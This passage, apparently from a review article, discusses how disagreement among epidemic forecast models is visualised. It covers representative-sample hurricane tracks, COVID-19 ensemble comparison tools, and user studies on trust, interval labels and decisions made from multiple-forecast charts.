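A designer can also leave out the summary and draw a few representative curves. This approach comes largely from hurricane forecasting. The National Hurricane Center's best-known chart is a cone around the predicted track, made from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's forecast errors over the previous five years. The cone widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain, but many viewers think the storm is growing. Cox, House and Lindell (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Predicted Hurricane Tracks*, replaced the cone with a set of possible paths that had the same statistics.

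Too many paths make a tangle, so the next problem was which ones to keep. Liu, Boone and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles*, wanted a subset that kept the distribution of the full ensemble but whose members did not overlap on the map. They worked with the storm's possible positions at one moment:

1. Estimate how crowded the positions are in each part of the map.
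2. Stretch the crowded parts and shrink the sparse ones until the positions are evenly spread.
3. Remove the most crowded position, again and again, until the chosen number is left.
4. Undo the stretching and draw the positions that remain.

The subset is dense where the original positions were dense, and two separate groups remain separate. *Visualizing Uncertain Tropical Cyclone Predictions using Representative Samples from Ensembles* (Liu, Padilla and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from positions to whole tracks.

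A simple way to choose a few epidemic curves that represent an ensemble is to rank them all by peak height and draw curves at even intervals in the ranking. Suppose 400 of 500 simulated curves peak at around 300 admissions and the other 100 at around 1,000. If the chart shows the 50th, 150th, 250th, 350th and 450th curves, four will show the small wave and one the large wave, which matches the proportions in the ensemble. Five curves picked at random would miss the large wave about one time in three.

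Each line shows a complete simulated epidemic with its actual peak, which a date-by-date band cannot show. However, a handful of lines will usually miss rare outcomes. If only 5 of the 500 curves exceed 2,000 admissions, a subset of five will almost certainly include none of them. The subset is also representative only in the respects the designer chose. Sorting by height doesn't balance the peak dates, so all five lines could show an early wave even if half of the simulations have a late one. A designer could account for both by treating each curve as a point, with its peak date on one axis and its peak height on the other, and applying the hurricane method to the points.

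## What do the interactive comparison tools show, and what have they found?

Unlike a printed chart, an interactive tool lets users choose the place, the week and the set of models, so one tool can cover an archive as large as the Forecast Hub's. Several groups built such tools during the pandemic. Some tools plot the forecasts, so users can see how far the models disagree on the day the forecasts come out. Others plot the errors, which can be calculated only once the recorded count is available.

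Two of the tools have almost the same name. EPIsembleVis, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, measures spread and error, while COVID-19 EnsembleVis, from the University of Illinois Chicago, measures only error.

### EPIsembleVis: spread and error together

The Oak Ridge tool came out in December 2021, paid for by the US government's coronavirus relief act. Its purpose is to evaluate the consistency of COVID-19 models, and it takes a user through three steps:

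1. Choose models whose predictions overlap in place and time. These form the ensemble.
2. Calculate the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and the error of each member against the recorded data.
3. Look at how the models' performance varies between places and weeks.

The choice of models in the first step determines which weeks the later steps can use. Suppose model A has forecasts for weeks 1 to 40, model B for weeks 11 to 40 and model C for weeks 1 to 20, all for the same states. A user who includes all three can use only weeks 11 to 20. Dropping C extends the range to weeks 11 to 40 but leaves only two models in the ensemble.

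The user could instead include whichever models are available each week, but then the spread can change just because the set of models did. If A and C predict 400 and 420 deaths for both week 10 and week 11, and B enters in week 11 with 500, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 43. Kim and colleagues faced the same problem in their clustering proposal and planned to fill the gaps with estimated values. Keeping only the overlap discards some real forecasts but adds no estimated ones.

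The second step calculates one spread for the whole ensemble and a separate error for each member. The three models used earlier predicted 350, 360 and 480 deaths when the count was 400, so the spread is a standard deviation of 59 and the errors are −50, −40 and +80. EPIsembleVis treats the spread as the "prediction uncertainty", although the spread leaves out any error that the models share.

Both numbers are still useful for past weeks, because a user can check whether weeks with a wide spread also had large errors, as Béchade and colleagues did with simulated outbreaks.

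For the third step, the tool has a map of data availability, a calendar of textured tiles, a rose chart and a "leaflet glyph" for time series. These charts pack several numbers into one mark. A tile can show one number by its colour and another by its texture. A rose chart is like a pie chart whose slices have equal angles but different lengths. A glyph is a small symbol whose parts stand for different quantities. Such charts are usually harder to read precisely. Doubling the length of a slice in a rose chart quadruples its area, so a value twice as large can look four times as large unless the designer corrects for it.

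The case study applied EPIsembleVis to the Hub's weekly forecasts for the United States and its territories. The tool can also collect new predictions automatically from online archives, using the search software Elasticsearch and its dashboard program Kibana, and its designers intended it to work for other countries. The case study shows that the tool can process real forecasts, but finding out whether it helps health officials make better use of them would take a test with users.

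### COVID-19 EnsembleVis: errors county by county

*COVID-19 EnsembleVis* (Srabanti, Marai and Miranda, 2021) describes a web tool for examining the Hub's forecasts at the US county level, where models differ most. The tool covers the Hub's combined forecast and 17 of its member models. Most of the 17 used case counts from Johns Hopkins University, and eight used data on people's movements.

The tool shows forecasts made two weeks ahead, for weeks from 6 April 2020 to 5 July 2021. The Hub accepted county forecasts only for cases, and only from July 2020, so the first three months should have nothing to show. For each county and week, the tool subtracts the recorded count from the predicted one. Blue marks a forecast that was too high and red one that was too low. Three views use this number:

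- A map colours each county by the combined forecast's average error over all weeks.
- A heat map has a row for each model and a column for each week. Each cell shows the model's average error over all counties, or its error in one county if the user has selected one. Light grey means that there was no forecast.
- A scatterplot has a point for each county in a given week. One axis is the county's population, on a logarithmic scale, and the other is the combined forecast's error divided by that population.

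A selection in one view changes the others. For example, a user can draw a box around some odd points in the scatterplot and see where those counties are on the map.

#### What the averages hide

The map and the heat map average errors with their signs, so misses in opposite directions cancel. Here are invented errors for three counties over four weeks:

| County | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average error | Average size of the error |
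|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +50 | −50 | +50 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Q | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | 5 |
| R | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The map would give county P the neutral colour of a perfect forecast and county Q a pale blue, although P's forecasts were ten times as far off. A signed average does show bias, as in county R, where forecasts are always 20 cases too low and a modeller could correct them. But someone looking for the places with the worst forecasts needs the last column, which the map doesn't show.

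The two views also use raw counts. If a model misses by 3,100 cases in Los Angeles County and is exactly right everywhere else, its average over the roughly 3,100 US counties is off by one case. A model that misses by one case in every county, always in the same direction, gets the same colour.

Srabanti and colleagues intended the tool to give a more detailed understanding of uncertainty, but none of its views directly shows the spread of the members' predictions or their prediction intervals. Users can work out the spread from the errors. Two models' errors for the same county and week are measured against the same recorded count, so the difference between the errors equals the difference between the predictions. The three models with errors of −50, −40 and +80 therefore made predictions that span 130 deaths. A user who selects one county can see how much the members disagreed, but only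 after the outcome is recorded, when it is too late to act on the disagreement.

#### Missouri, Texas and Cook County

Srabanti and colleagues give three examples of findings from the tool. The best concerns Missouri. In Week 47, the scatterplot showed a group of counties with unusually large errors, and the map showed that most were in that state. The weeks seem to count from the start of the data, which puts Week 47 in about early March 2021. On 8 March, the state's health department added 81,206 previously unreported infections to its records, equal to about 1.3% of Missouri's population.

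No model could have forecast that. The forecasters were judged against a count that included old infections, as had happened in Poland the previous November. The tool showed the place and the week, and the explanation came from the health department's records. The map's averages are a poor guide to where to look, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a Missouri county had an error of −700 in that week and +14 in each of 50 others, its average error would be zero.

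The Texas finding is weaker. In Week 42, about five weeks earlier, most of the outlying counties were in Texas. Texas has 254 counties, around 8% of the national total, so a majority is far more than chance would give. But many of those counties have very few people, and the scatterplot divides by population. An error of 10 cases is 1% of a county of 1,000 people, while a county of a million would need an error of 10,000 to stand out as much. Some of the outliers could therefore be small errors in counties with few people. Srabanti and colleagues say they can't tell precisely why so many outliers were in Texas, and mention data availability and the models' settings as things to discuss.

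The heat map for a single county could narrow this down, because different causes should leave different patterns:

| Pattern in the heat map | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every model is far too low for one week, then back to normal | The recorded count jumped, for example because of late reports |
| Every model is too low for several weeks, then too high | The models are following a wave with a delay |
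| One model is far off while the others are close | A problem with that model |

The third example is Cook County, which contains Chicago. Srabanti and colleagues looked at it because they were working with public health experts on the effects of COVID-19 on underrepresented communities there. The member models' errors were mostly negative at first and became positive over time. One hypothesis is that the models had missed the heavy loss of life in long-term care facilities.

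That explanation doesn't fit well, because the Hub's county forecasts are for cases, so deaths can matter only indirectly, through the outbreaks that caused them. Missing those outbreaks would explain why forecasts were too low, but not why they were later too high. The errors may instead follow a more ordinary pattern that Johansson and colleagues found in state forecasts, which were too low while waves grew and too high while they faded. Comparing the errors with Cook County's recorded cases would help decide between these explanations, but the tool doesn't plot the recorded cases.

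Searching this way can also mislead. With 17 models, about 3,100 counties and some 50 weeks of forecasts, the tool could hold up to 2.6 million errors, so some state will always look strange in some week. A striking cluster is a reason to check the records, as in Missouri. Srabanti and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and they want a later version to guide users towards interesting patterns. Their paper includes no test with users, and population size is the only population characteristic it compares with errors, although they had hoped to include social and demographic variables.

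### covidcompare.io: a tool tested with eight people

The two research tools focus on the United States. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* (Akre, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes covidcompare.io, a website that compared six models of COVID-19 deaths in many countries and in US states. It went online in December 2020 and has three main pages.

The first page shows the models' current forecasts of daily deaths alongside the last three months of recorded deaths. Users can switch models on and off and add 95% prediction intervals where a team publishes them. The second page is a heat map of past errors, with a row for each model and a column for each number of weeks ahead. The third plots every version of one model's forecasts for a country over the recorded deaths.

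The heat map uses the median absolute percentage error. If the recorded count is 400, a forecast that is 50 too high and one that is 50 too low both have an error of 12.5%, so the two don't cancel out. The measure doesn't show the direction of the errors, which users can see on the third page. A model that always predicts too few deaths is easy to spot there because all its old forecasts lie below the line of recorded deaths.

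Akre and colleagues give an example of using the pages together. In mid-December 2020, a policymaker wants to know how many Americans will be dying each day by March, but the forecasts differ a good deal. The heat map shows that the models from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and the University of Southern California are the most accurate at long range in rich countries. The third page shows that the Southern California model has predicted too few US deaths for four months. That model forecasts a decline by March, so the policymaker concludes that deaths may not fall as much as it predicts.

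The last step assumes that a model's bias will continue. Deaths were mostly rising in those four months, and forecasts tend to be too low when deaths are rising. By March the epidemic might well be shrinking, when forecasts tend to be too high, so correcting the forecast upwards could make it worse. It would be safer to check how the model did the last time deaths were falling, which users can do on the third page by choosing which months of forecasts to display.

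Between December 2020 and June 2021 the site had more than 4,600 visitors from 85 countries, 54% of them from the United States. Over half came in the first month, when posts on Twitter drew attention to it. Monthly visitors rose from 344 in March 2021 to 504 in May, which Akre and colleagues interpret as the beginning of natural growth. They also note that only 31% of visitors left without going past the landing page. This figure is hard to interpret because the landing page shows the current forecasts, so some of those visitors may have found what they needed there.

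The site also had a proper usability test, which is rare among these tools. Eight public health professionals acted as advisers in Brazil and estimated what the country's total COVID-19 deaths would be in eight weeks, while a researcher watched over a video call. They then rated how useful and clear the system was on a standard 19-question form. Their ratings were significantly better than the average from 21 earlier studies of other systems.

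Watching users was more informative than the ratings. The site returned to the default country whenever a user moved to another page, so users often read figures for the wrong place until they noticed. Someone comparing models' errors in Brazil could have been looking at errors for another country.

Another limit is that the person who built the site also ran the interviews, which may have made participants kinder about it. Akre and colleagues asked how people liked the tool, but did not report whether participants' estimates for Brazil came close to the eventual count, or whether those estimates would have been worse with an ordinary chart of the forecasts. The researchers also note that the result may not hold for the general public.

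### The Forecast Hub's own viewer

The Forecast Hub had a simpler tool on its public website. According to Cramer and colleagues, users could choose the outcome, place, prediction interval and models, and the tool plotted the forecasts against the recorded data. One screen from July 2021 shows national death forecasts from 39 models, each with point forecasts and a 50% interval for one to four weeks ahead.

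The most valuable control may be the one that let users choose the issue date of the recorded data, and so see the counts as they stood when the teams made their forecasts. For Missouri in March 2021, data issued before 8 March would show what the forecasters had to work with, while later data would include the extra 81,206 infections. EnsembleVis mixes the two. Likewise, the spike in Ohio's deaths in February 2021 would appear with one issue date but not with another.

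The viewer plotted forecasts rather than errors, so it showed disagreement as soon as the forecasts arrived. Users had to compare them with past performance by eye. The Hub's entire website had over half a million views in its first two years, but that total doesn't separate people who compared models from those who only looked at the combined forecast.

*CovidVisualized* (Pourmalek, 2022) took a much simpler approach. It compiled the estimates of five international models for the world and for individual countries, and proposed using them as an early warning. If one or more of the models predicted a rise in the next one to three months, it recommended that a government's advisers consider stronger measures.

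Unlike a median, this rule responds even when only one model predicts a rise, which would have helped at the start of the Delta and Omicron waves in the United States. But it must also produce many false alarms. Suppose each of five models wrongly predicts a rise in one quiet month out of five. At least one of them gives a false alarm in 67% of quiet months if their errors are independent, and in 20% if they always err together. A planner would need to know how much the real models' errors overlap before deciding how seriously to take a single upward curve.

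### When the designers sat with the modellers

All of these tools take finished forecasts from several teams, but visualisation researchers in Britain worked directly with the people building the models. *Visualization for epidemiological modelling* (Dykes, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Scottish COVID-19 Response Consortium, a group of about 150 scientists and software developers, asked for help in May 2020. More than 20 volunteers from 11 universities and two companies joined. Four groups each worked with one modelling team, and three others built general tools.

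The graphics helped most with comparison. One modelling team used a map that divided Scotland into a grid, with a small symbol in each square. The symbol had a row for each ten-year age band, and coloured lengths along the row showed what share of that age group was in each stage of the disease. Sparsely populated squares were faded so that they did not distract from the cities. By switching between two runs of the model, the team found faults in the model's code and could check whether a change in its assumptions had the expected effect.

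Another group drew the chains of infection in a simulated outbreak, with a point for each person and a line for each transmission. The drawing showed many small, separate chains because the model was infecting people at random too often, so the modellers lowered the rate. Comparing runs by their reproduction numbers, a single figure for each run, had not made this clear. A third set of graphics, of people's movements between places, showed that the model's behaviour unexpectedly depended on the size of the areas into which it grouped the population.

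In these cases the graphics helped the teams find a cause and make a correction, while EnsembleVis mostly suggested possible causes to investigate. This is probably because the Scottish teams could open the code, change one thing and run the model again. The Forecast Hub doesn't hold the models' code, so someone who sees most of its models miss in one state has to guess why or write to the teams. Srabanti and colleagues mention the same limitation, and suggest that later tools use the code that some teams publish.

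Many attempts also failed. Using colour to show location did not work, and neither did animation when too many things changed at once. Some tools ran too slowly to be properly interactive, and there was no time to fix them. The modellers were often too busy to answer questions, so several designers built flexible tools that they could adjust quickly when a modeller was free. Some volunteers sat silently in the modellers' video meetings to learn what the modellers needed, and they recommend doing this in future.

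The account is based on 29 notebooks in which the volunteers described methods they had chosen to write about, so Dykes and colleagues call their recommendations tentative. People reviewing their own work are likely to remember the successes, although a fault in a program's code is easier to verify than a favorable opinion of a chart.

EnsembleDashVis, another similarly named tool, came out of the Scottish effort and forms part of a doctoral thesis by Wang at the University of Nottingham. It is a dashboard that helps modellers interpret many runs of a single simulation model. Like the other Scottish tools, it compares runs of one model under different settings, unlike the two tools that compare rival models.

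### What is in use in 2026

The original Forecast Hub has closed, but its *Data* page still offers the interactive viewer and the archive, which has over 100 million rows. The project page for EnsembleVis (*COVID-19 EnsembleVis*, 2021) at EVL, the Chicago laboratory that built the tool, lists the project as ongoing. The code is public, but the forecasts in the published version end in July 2021.

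EPIsembleVis has influenced researchers more visibly than health departments. Basheer, Saidi and colleagues (2026), in *A one health visual analytics approach for syndromic surveillance*, cite it as an example of how interactive graphics help people compare epidemic models, but argue that such systems tend to handle one kind of data or one stage of the work. Instead of comparing different models, their own dashboards let analysts add or remove a model's data sources, including wastewater measurements and the health of pets, and see how its predictions change. In one application, to COVID-19 hospital admissions in Oklahoma, the value of the animal data depended on the species and on what else the model included.

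Newer forecast tools are aimed more directly at officials. In *RespiLens*, Przykucki and Lemaitre describe a web app that takes COVID-19, influenza and RSV forecasts from CDC's hubs and puts them in one chart per place and date. They built it for state health departments and the public because they think many existing viewers suit academics better. The California Department of Public Health's *Modeling Communicable Diseases to Inform State and Local Response* describes CalCAT, the state's own tool for comparing models of the same three diseases, which also shows combined estimates. State staff regularly review the models that go into those estimates, a check that a viewer drawing on an open hub does not have.

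The chart that CDC publishes with its own forecasts now also shows some of the disagreement among models. CDC draws each model's forecast of hospital admissions as a grey line without an interval, and the combined forecast as a blue line with a blue band for its 95% interval. The grey lines can lie outside the band because the combined forecast is a median ensemble. For the three forecasts used earlier, with means of 800, 1,000 and 1,200, two of the grey lines would lie outside the band.

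## How do readers interpret forecasts that disagree?

Researchers have tested how people read the separate lines and the band on charts like CDC's, mostly by asking online volunteers to rate a chart, predict what will happen or make a decision. Many of the experiments use multiple-forecast charts, which draw several models' forecasts as lines and leave readers to judge the uncertainty from how far apart the lines are.

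The most detailed study of COVID-19 charts is *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* by Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022). They tested 1,299 US adults in three experiments, using real forecasts of weekly deaths from the Forecast Hub's viewer.

### How many lines do people trust?

In the first experiment, 200 people each saw 16 charts of forecasts made for mid-November 2021. One chart showed only the Hub's combined forecast as a single line, another showed that forecast's 95% interval, and the other 14 showed forecasts from between 2 and 15 models. Participants rated how trustworthy each chart was, from 0 to 100. They then predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks, or said they were unsure.

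Padilla and colleagues scored a predicted fall as −1, no change as 0 and a rise as 1, and left out unsure answers. Weekly deaths fell by 32%, from 8,457 to 5,716, so lower scores were closer to what happened. The table gives the difference in score between some of the charts and the 95% interval.

| Chart | Trust, in points | Predicted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast, one line | −10.5 | 0.00 |
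| 2 models | −35.9 | −0.12 |
| 4 models | −25.3 | +0.05 |
| 5 models | −26.4 | −0.68 |
| 6 models | −22.4 | −0.19 |
| 9 models | −19.5 | −0.54 |
| 15 models | −18.6 | −0.49 |

Trust generally rose as the number of lines increased from two to nine, and further lines made no reliable difference. People trusted nine lines more than two to five, but not reliably more than six. However many lines were shown, people trusted them at least 18 points less than the interval. They trusted coloured lines about 5 points less than grey ones.

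In their explanations, 39% of the 499 participants in the first two experiments said the number of lines had affected their ratings. About 14% said more lines made them trust a chart more, and 6% said more lines made them trust it less. Some reported both effects, and one wrote that a chart looks trustworthy if it shows either many models or only one.

About a fifth of participants decided how much to trust the forecasts by how closely the models agreed, though agreement is only a weak sign of accuracy. Another 17% relied on their existing beliefs about COVID-19, and many of them trusted the forecasts that confirmed those beliefs.

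Padilla and colleagues also asked participants why the models disagreed. A third mentioned different models or assumptions and a quarter mentioned different data, both of which are correct. But 35 people thought each model used data from a different state, although the chart was labeled as showing forecasts for the whole country.

The second experiment, with 299 people, used models whose forecasts stayed roughly within the 95% interval. People again trusted the interval most, but this time trust did not clearly level off as lines were added. The lines were so close together that many participants could not tell how many there were. Almost everyone could count eight lines to within one, but only 29% could do so for 15. The best number of lines therefore depends on how much they overlap, and when models agree closely, readers may be unable to tell many lines apart.

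Two other groups in this experiment saw the same charts with an extra line for the most optimistic or most pessimistic forecast. Staff at a government agency had told the researchers that planners need to see the worst case. Trust levelled off after seven forecasts with the optimistic line and after five with the pessimistic line.

The extra line confused readers more on the chart with the interval. Without the line, 5 of 99 people were unsure where deaths were heading. With an optimistic line, 24 of 100 were unsure, and with a pessimistic one, 20 of 100. A line outside the interval seems to make people doubt what the interval means.

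Interactive tools such as the Hub's viewer let readers choose how many lines to see. In *Effects of Forecast Number, Order, and Cost in Multiple Forecast Visualizations*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024) similarly let people choose how many wind-speed forecasts to use in making decisions, starting with one and adding up to 19 more.

### Do people read the percentage on a band?

Readers might trust the 95% interval because of the number 95. In February 2022, Padilla and colleagues tested this by showing 800 people the same chart and changing only the percentage on its label.

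| Label on the interval | Average trust |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50.7 |
| 50% | 52.9 |
| 95% | 70.3 |
| 99% | 66.5 |

People noticed the label, since they trusted 95% and 99% 12 to 17 points more than 25% and 50%. But they did not reliably distinguish the two low percentages from each other, or the two high ones.

Padilla and colleagues find the trust rating for the 25% label particularly worrying, because the outcome should fall outside that band three times in four. Their concern assumes that participants were rating how likely the band was to contain the outcome. If participants were instead rating the forecasters' honesty, the label need not affect the rating, because a 25% interval that covers 25% of outcomes is as well calibrated as a 95% interval that covers 95%. The results don't show which one participants were rating, because they decided for themselves what trust meant.

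Some readers trust a 95% label more, but the 95% intervals in COVID-19 forecasts often contained the actual outcome less than 95% of the time, and the chart did not show this.

### Which charts lead to better predictions?

In November 2021, people predicted the trend worst when they saw the interval or the single line, although they trusted those charts most. They predicted it best with the five-model chart. The second experiment gave a similar result, with scores for charts of five or more models 0.75 to 0.88 lower than for the interval.

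In the first experiment, adding a fifth model to four improved the score a great deal, but adding a sixth undid most of the improvement. This suggests that the particular lines, which the researchers had picked by hand, mattered as well as their number. People who saw the optimistic extra line also did better than those who saw the pessimistic one, because deaths went down. If deaths had risen, the pessimistic line would probably have helped more.

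All these trend scores come from one forecast date and one outcome. Padilla and colleagues also acknowledge that some people could consider "staying the same" an acceptable answer even after a fall.

In *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed participants Hub forecasts of deaths from November 2020 to April 2022, described only as forecasts for "a type of disease". Each participant saw one chart design throughout. For each of five dates, participants clicked on the chart to estimate deaths four weeks ahead and to mark a range of possible outcomes. They rated their trust, then saw the true count and rated their surprise from 0 to 100.

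The first experiment compared seven designs and kept the answers of 695 people. The designs included a chart with a line for every model, a chart of eight selected lines, a 95% interval calculated from the models' forecasts, and a single line for their mean. A violin plot showed the distribution of forecasts as a shape that is widest where most forecasts lie, and a density plot showed it as a curve.

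| Design | Error, compared with all lines | Chance that a reader's range contained the outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models' lines | – | 52% | 47 |
| Eight selected lines | 16% smaller | 60% | 38 |
| 95% interval | 4% larger | 37% | 53 |
| Violin plot | 4% larger | 30% | 58 |
| Density plot | 11% larger | 29% | 58 |
| Mean only | 5% larger | 16% | 57 |

The chances in the third column come from the study's statistical model, for a typical participant on a typical date. In the second column, only the chart with eight selected lines and the density plot differed reliably from the chart with all the lines. Showing every model therefore did not reliably improve people's single best guess compared with showing the interval, whereas it did improve their trend predictions in November 2021.

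People who saw all the forecast lines drew ranges that contained the outcome 52% of the time, compared with 37% for people who saw an interval. People who saw only the mean drew ranges 43% narrower than those who saw all the lines, and their ranges usually missed the outcome. Readers who see a single line apparently allow for too little uncertainty.

The eight selected lines produced the least error and surprise, but Zou and colleagues had added that design later and recruited its group several weeks after the others. That group's average age was 34, lower than the average for all participants. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with four designs and usable data from 389 participants. The eight lines again reduced error, by 11%, and surprise, by about 9 points. In the first experiment this chart had also seemed to take less effort to read, but the second did not confirm it.

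The choice of dates may have favoured the eight-line design. Zou and colleagues picked five dates with different relationships between forecast and outcome, and the forecasts matched the outcome on only one, 8 May 2021, when all the designs did well. The method for selecting the eight lines deliberately favours outliers, which helps readers most when the bulk of the models are wrong, and nobody can know in advance how often that will happen.

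### Choosing which models to draw

Zou and colleagues selected the lines by grouping forecasts for the fourth week that had similar values, adjusting how close the values had to be until there were eight groups. They drew one forecast at random from each group, repeated the draw, and picked by eye a set of lines that were evenly spread and did not tangle.

The nine invented forecasts used earlier were 360, 390, 400, 430, 450, 700, 720, 770 and 9,000 deaths. If forecasts within 60 deaths of each other count as neighbours, the chart has three lines, one for a group of five models, one for a group of three, and one for the model that predicts 9,000. A reader who takes each line as equally likely would give that last model a one-in-three chance of being right, up from one in nine if each model were equally likely.

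*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* uses another method, which preserves the proportions better. It takes evenly spaced percentiles of the ensemble and draws the forecast closest to each. For the nine invented forecasts, five lines would be 360, 400 and 450 from the largest group, 720 from the middle group, and the outlier at 9,000.

In the first of that study's two experiments, 480 people saw forecasts of global temperature as 22 lines, nine lines, a 95% band, or a 95% band with a 50% band inside it. Some sets of forecasts clustered around the middle, some were evenly spread and some formed two groups. People who saw bands tended to assume that the forecasts clustered around the middle, even when they didn't, and perceived a narrower range of plausible outcomes. People who saw lines were better at recognizing the true arrangement, especially with 22 lines.

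Misreading a forecast band matters most when an ensemble's forecasts have split into two groups, because readers may take the gap between the groups for the most likely outcome.

A designer could make a line thicker or darker to show that it represents more models or a better one. In the second climate experiment, with 900 people, varying the thickness or opacity of lines did not harm people's sense of how the forecasts were distributed, but very faint lines made the range of outcomes seem narrower.

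Zou and colleagues found a similar problem with COVID-19 forecasts. One of their charts joined groups of forecasts from week to week and drew the connections darker where more models followed them. One participant said they set their range by the highest and lowest of the darkest lines. Readers' ranges contained the outcome less often with this chart than with the plain lines.

In the second experiment, a version without the shading raised the chance that a person's range contained the outcome to about 70%, compared with 51% for the chart showing all the lines. This was partly because people drew ranges 27% wider, and they rated the chart about a third of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Someone deciding how many spare beds to keep might accept a wider range, but any range will contain the outcome if it is wide enough.

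### Averaging by eye, and picking a winner

Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, studied how people arrive at one prediction from several forecasts. They ran two experiments with 500 people each, showing two forecasts in one and four in the other. The forecasts were of hypothetical events and either agreed closely or disagreed. Participants saw the forecasts as medians, 95% intervals, bands of one standard deviation, density plots, or animations that show one possible outcome at a time.

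Many people tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others chose one forecast as the most likely and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two curves cross or the small caps at the ends of an interval.

An invented example shows how these habits can lead to errors. Two equally credible models forecast weekly deaths as normal distributions with means of 800 and 1,200, each with a standard deviation of 100. If one of the two is right and nobody knows which, a reader who predicts the average, 1,000, will typically miss by 224 deaths, compared with 300 for a reader who picks one model. Picking one model sometimes gives a nearly perfect prediction, which may make the habit hard to give up.

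The two density curves also cross at 1,000, so a reader who uses the crossing point gets the same answer as one who averages the two means. But if the second model's standard deviation is 200, the curves cross at about 966, while the average is still 1,000. The crossing point is only the outcome that has the same probability density under both models, and it moves when a team changes the width of its forecast.

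Averaging two forecasts is not always the best way to use them. A planner who has to prepare for whichever model is right may need to prepare for the higher forecast of 1,200 deaths, which the average doesn't show. Choosing the higher forecast for this reason is cautious, even if it would count as picking a winner in a prediction task.

### Leaning towards the worst case

In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025), participants managed a fictional Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from frost. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. On average, blankets were therefore worth sending if the chance of frost was at least 20% (1,000/5,000).

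After practising with single forecasts, people saw forecasts from several agencies, drawn as curves from which they could read the chance of frost. Sarma and colleagues used the decisions to estimate how much weight people gave to the most and the least alarming forecast. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, a person acts as if the chance of frost were

*w* × (highest chance) + (1 − *w*) × (lowest chance)

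In the first experiment, with 156 people, the seven forecasts were evenly spread, and the average participant gave the worst case a weight of about 74%. In the second, with 142 people, 19 of the 20 forecasts were close together at one end and one was an outlier at the other. The last column shows how people would judge an invented set of forecasts that put the chance of frost between 10% and 50%.

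| Arrangement of the forecasts | Weight on the worst case | Chance of frost people act on |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 74% | 40% |
| Most near the worst case | 86% | 44% |
| Most near the best case | 36% | 24% |

People mostly followed the cluster. If they had ignored the outlier and averaged the other forecasts, the weights in the last two rows would have been about 83% and 15%. They therefore discarded a lone reassuring forecast almost completely but were still somewhat influenced by a lone alarming one.

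Participants were divided in ways the average does not show. When the alarming forecast was the outlier, about 39% of them gave the worst case a weight below 20%, while 31% gave it a weight above 50%.

A median would leave out an alarming outlier, as the Hub's median did with the one model that foresaw the Delta wave. Readers who saw every model's line might on average have given that model more attention. But if they behaved like the participants in the frost study, about four in ten would have largely ignored it.

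Whether leaning towards the worst case is a mistake depends on the decision rule. One rule treats every forecast as equally likely and averages them. In the third row, with 19 forecasts at 10% and one at 50%, the average is 12%, and blankets are not worth sending. Critics object that having no reason to prefer one forecast is not evidence that all are equally likely, and that the average changes with the number of agencies that publish. Another rule chooses the action whose worst expected result is least bad, and here that action is sending blankets.

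Because researchers disagree about these rules, Sarma and colleagues did not score the decisions with several forecasts, although participants believed that their performance counted.

Participants were cautious about which forecast to believe, but not when deciding whether to send blankets. They typically waited until the chance of frost was about 31%, well above the break-even point of 20%. At least 23 people said they had been careful for the sake of the alpacas, and one described a threshold of 40% as the safe choice. In the third row of the table, the average participant would keep the blankets at home at a 24% chance of frost, although they are worth sending at that chance.

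Designers can change how much the clustering matters. Sarma and colleagues also tested the p-box, a chart that draws only the outer edges of the set of curves. With evenly spread forecasts, people gave the worst case almost the same weight (77%) as they did with separate lines. Forecasts inside the edges don't change a p-box, so clusters among them cannot influence its readers. But a single faulty model can set the edge, just as it can set a worst-case curve.

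### Do conflicting forecasts change people's minds?

A chart can affect how threatened people feel as well as what they predict. Padilla and colleagues describe their earlier experiments from 2020, in which people rated the risk from COVID-19 to themselves and others before and after seeing a chart of deaths. The charts that most consistently raised perceived risk showed either all 35 available models or six that a modelling expert had chosen.

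Charts of cumulative deaths, which can never fall, consistently raised perceived risk, while the effect of charts of weekly deaths varied with the recent trend. In the first of these experiments, a chart with a 50% interval lowered perceived risk when weekly deaths were declining. Participants' risk ratings have no correct answer, so these results show which charts worry people but not which ones give them a more accurate idea of their risk.

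Leffrang and Müller measured numerical estimates instead and found a different pattern. According to Padilla and colleagues, participants estimated COVID-19 hospitalizations one, two and three weeks ahead, before and after seeing a forecast chart. Those who saw an ensemble were less willing to move their estimates towards the forecast than those who saw a single line or a 95% interval.

The two findings are compatible, because someone may feel more at risk after seeing a few steep curves without knowing which number to adopt. Keeping one's original estimate can also be reasonable. If a person expects 500 hospital admissions, a chart with a single forecast of 650 contradicts that guess. If the chart shows forecasts from 400 to 900, the guess falls within their range, and the person has less reason to abandon it. Whether keeping the guess does harm depends on how accurate it was.

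### Trust and accuracy in the design of a chart

Health agencies want charts that people both trust and read correctly. These goals conflicted in the 2021 experiments, but the conflict may be smaller in practice. Padilla's participants rated 16 charts one after another, which encouraged them to compare, and they trusted nine lines 19.5 points less than the interval on a 100-point scale. In Zou and colleagues' first experiment, each person saw only one design, and the interval scored 0.18 points higher than the full set of lines on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

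People who visit an agency's website see one chart rather than 15 alternatives, so the smaller difference is probably the better guide. The comparison is rough, however, because the studies used different scales and designs.

*Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study, presents the eight selected lines as a compromise between drawing every forecast and merging them all. Zou and colleagues recommend such a subset for designers without a more specific goal. If trust is the priority, they suggest an interval or a violin plot.

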